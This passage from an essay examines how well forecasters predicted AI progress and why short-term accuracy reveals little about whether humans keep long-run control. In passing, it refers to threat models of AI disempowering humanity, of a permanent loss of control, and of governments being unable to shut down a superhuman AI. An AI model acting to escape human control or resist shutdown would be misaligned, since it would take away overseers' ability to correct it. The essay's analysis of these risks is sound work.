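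None of these questions directly measures whether people will shape the long-run future. The survey combined extinction and disempowerment, which would affect people very differently, and had no question about a future in which a few people controlled obedient AI systems and everyone else had no say. Surveys show that a large share of AI researchers, who know the technology best, consider a permanent loss of control possible. They have less expertise in how governments and companies would respond, and no one has experience of societies with superhuman AI.

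### Recent forecasts and the far future

The tournament's participants also estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Benjamin Todd scored a more recent set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about AI progress, but he predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics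 problems, would be 32% by the end of the year, and models had reached 94% by September.

This record is a good reason to discount forecasts of slow progress that rest mainly on a superforecaster's reputation, but not to trust company leaders about what AI will do to human control. Those leaders were nearly right about capabilities and revenue, which they could observe closely and partly influence. A person can predict next year's test scores accurately without knowing whether a government will be able to shut down a superhuman AI in 2040.

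Forecasters learn by making many similar predictions and finding out which were wrong. Someone who forecasts 18 months ahead can do this several times in a decade, but can't do it even once for the year 3000. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with any particular view of long-term risk. Identifying the best short-term forecasters would therefore do little to settle the disagreement about extinction risk.

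Forecasting skill may also decline quickly as forecasts look further ahead. If a forecaster lost a tenth of her remaining skill with each additional 18 months, she would keep about 12% of it at 30 years, less than 0.1% at a century, and almost none at a thousand years. The real rate of decline is unknown and probably differs between subjects. Physicists can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because nothing people do will alter it, whereas laws and values change partly in response to what people expect.

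Short-term forecasts would matter much more if events in the next few years fixed conditions for the far future. We could then learn a lot about later centuries by predicting who will control the first superhuman AI. The recent errors also matter because anyone who expected slower progress expected more time to test training methods, negotiate limits and pass laws before superhuman AI arrived.
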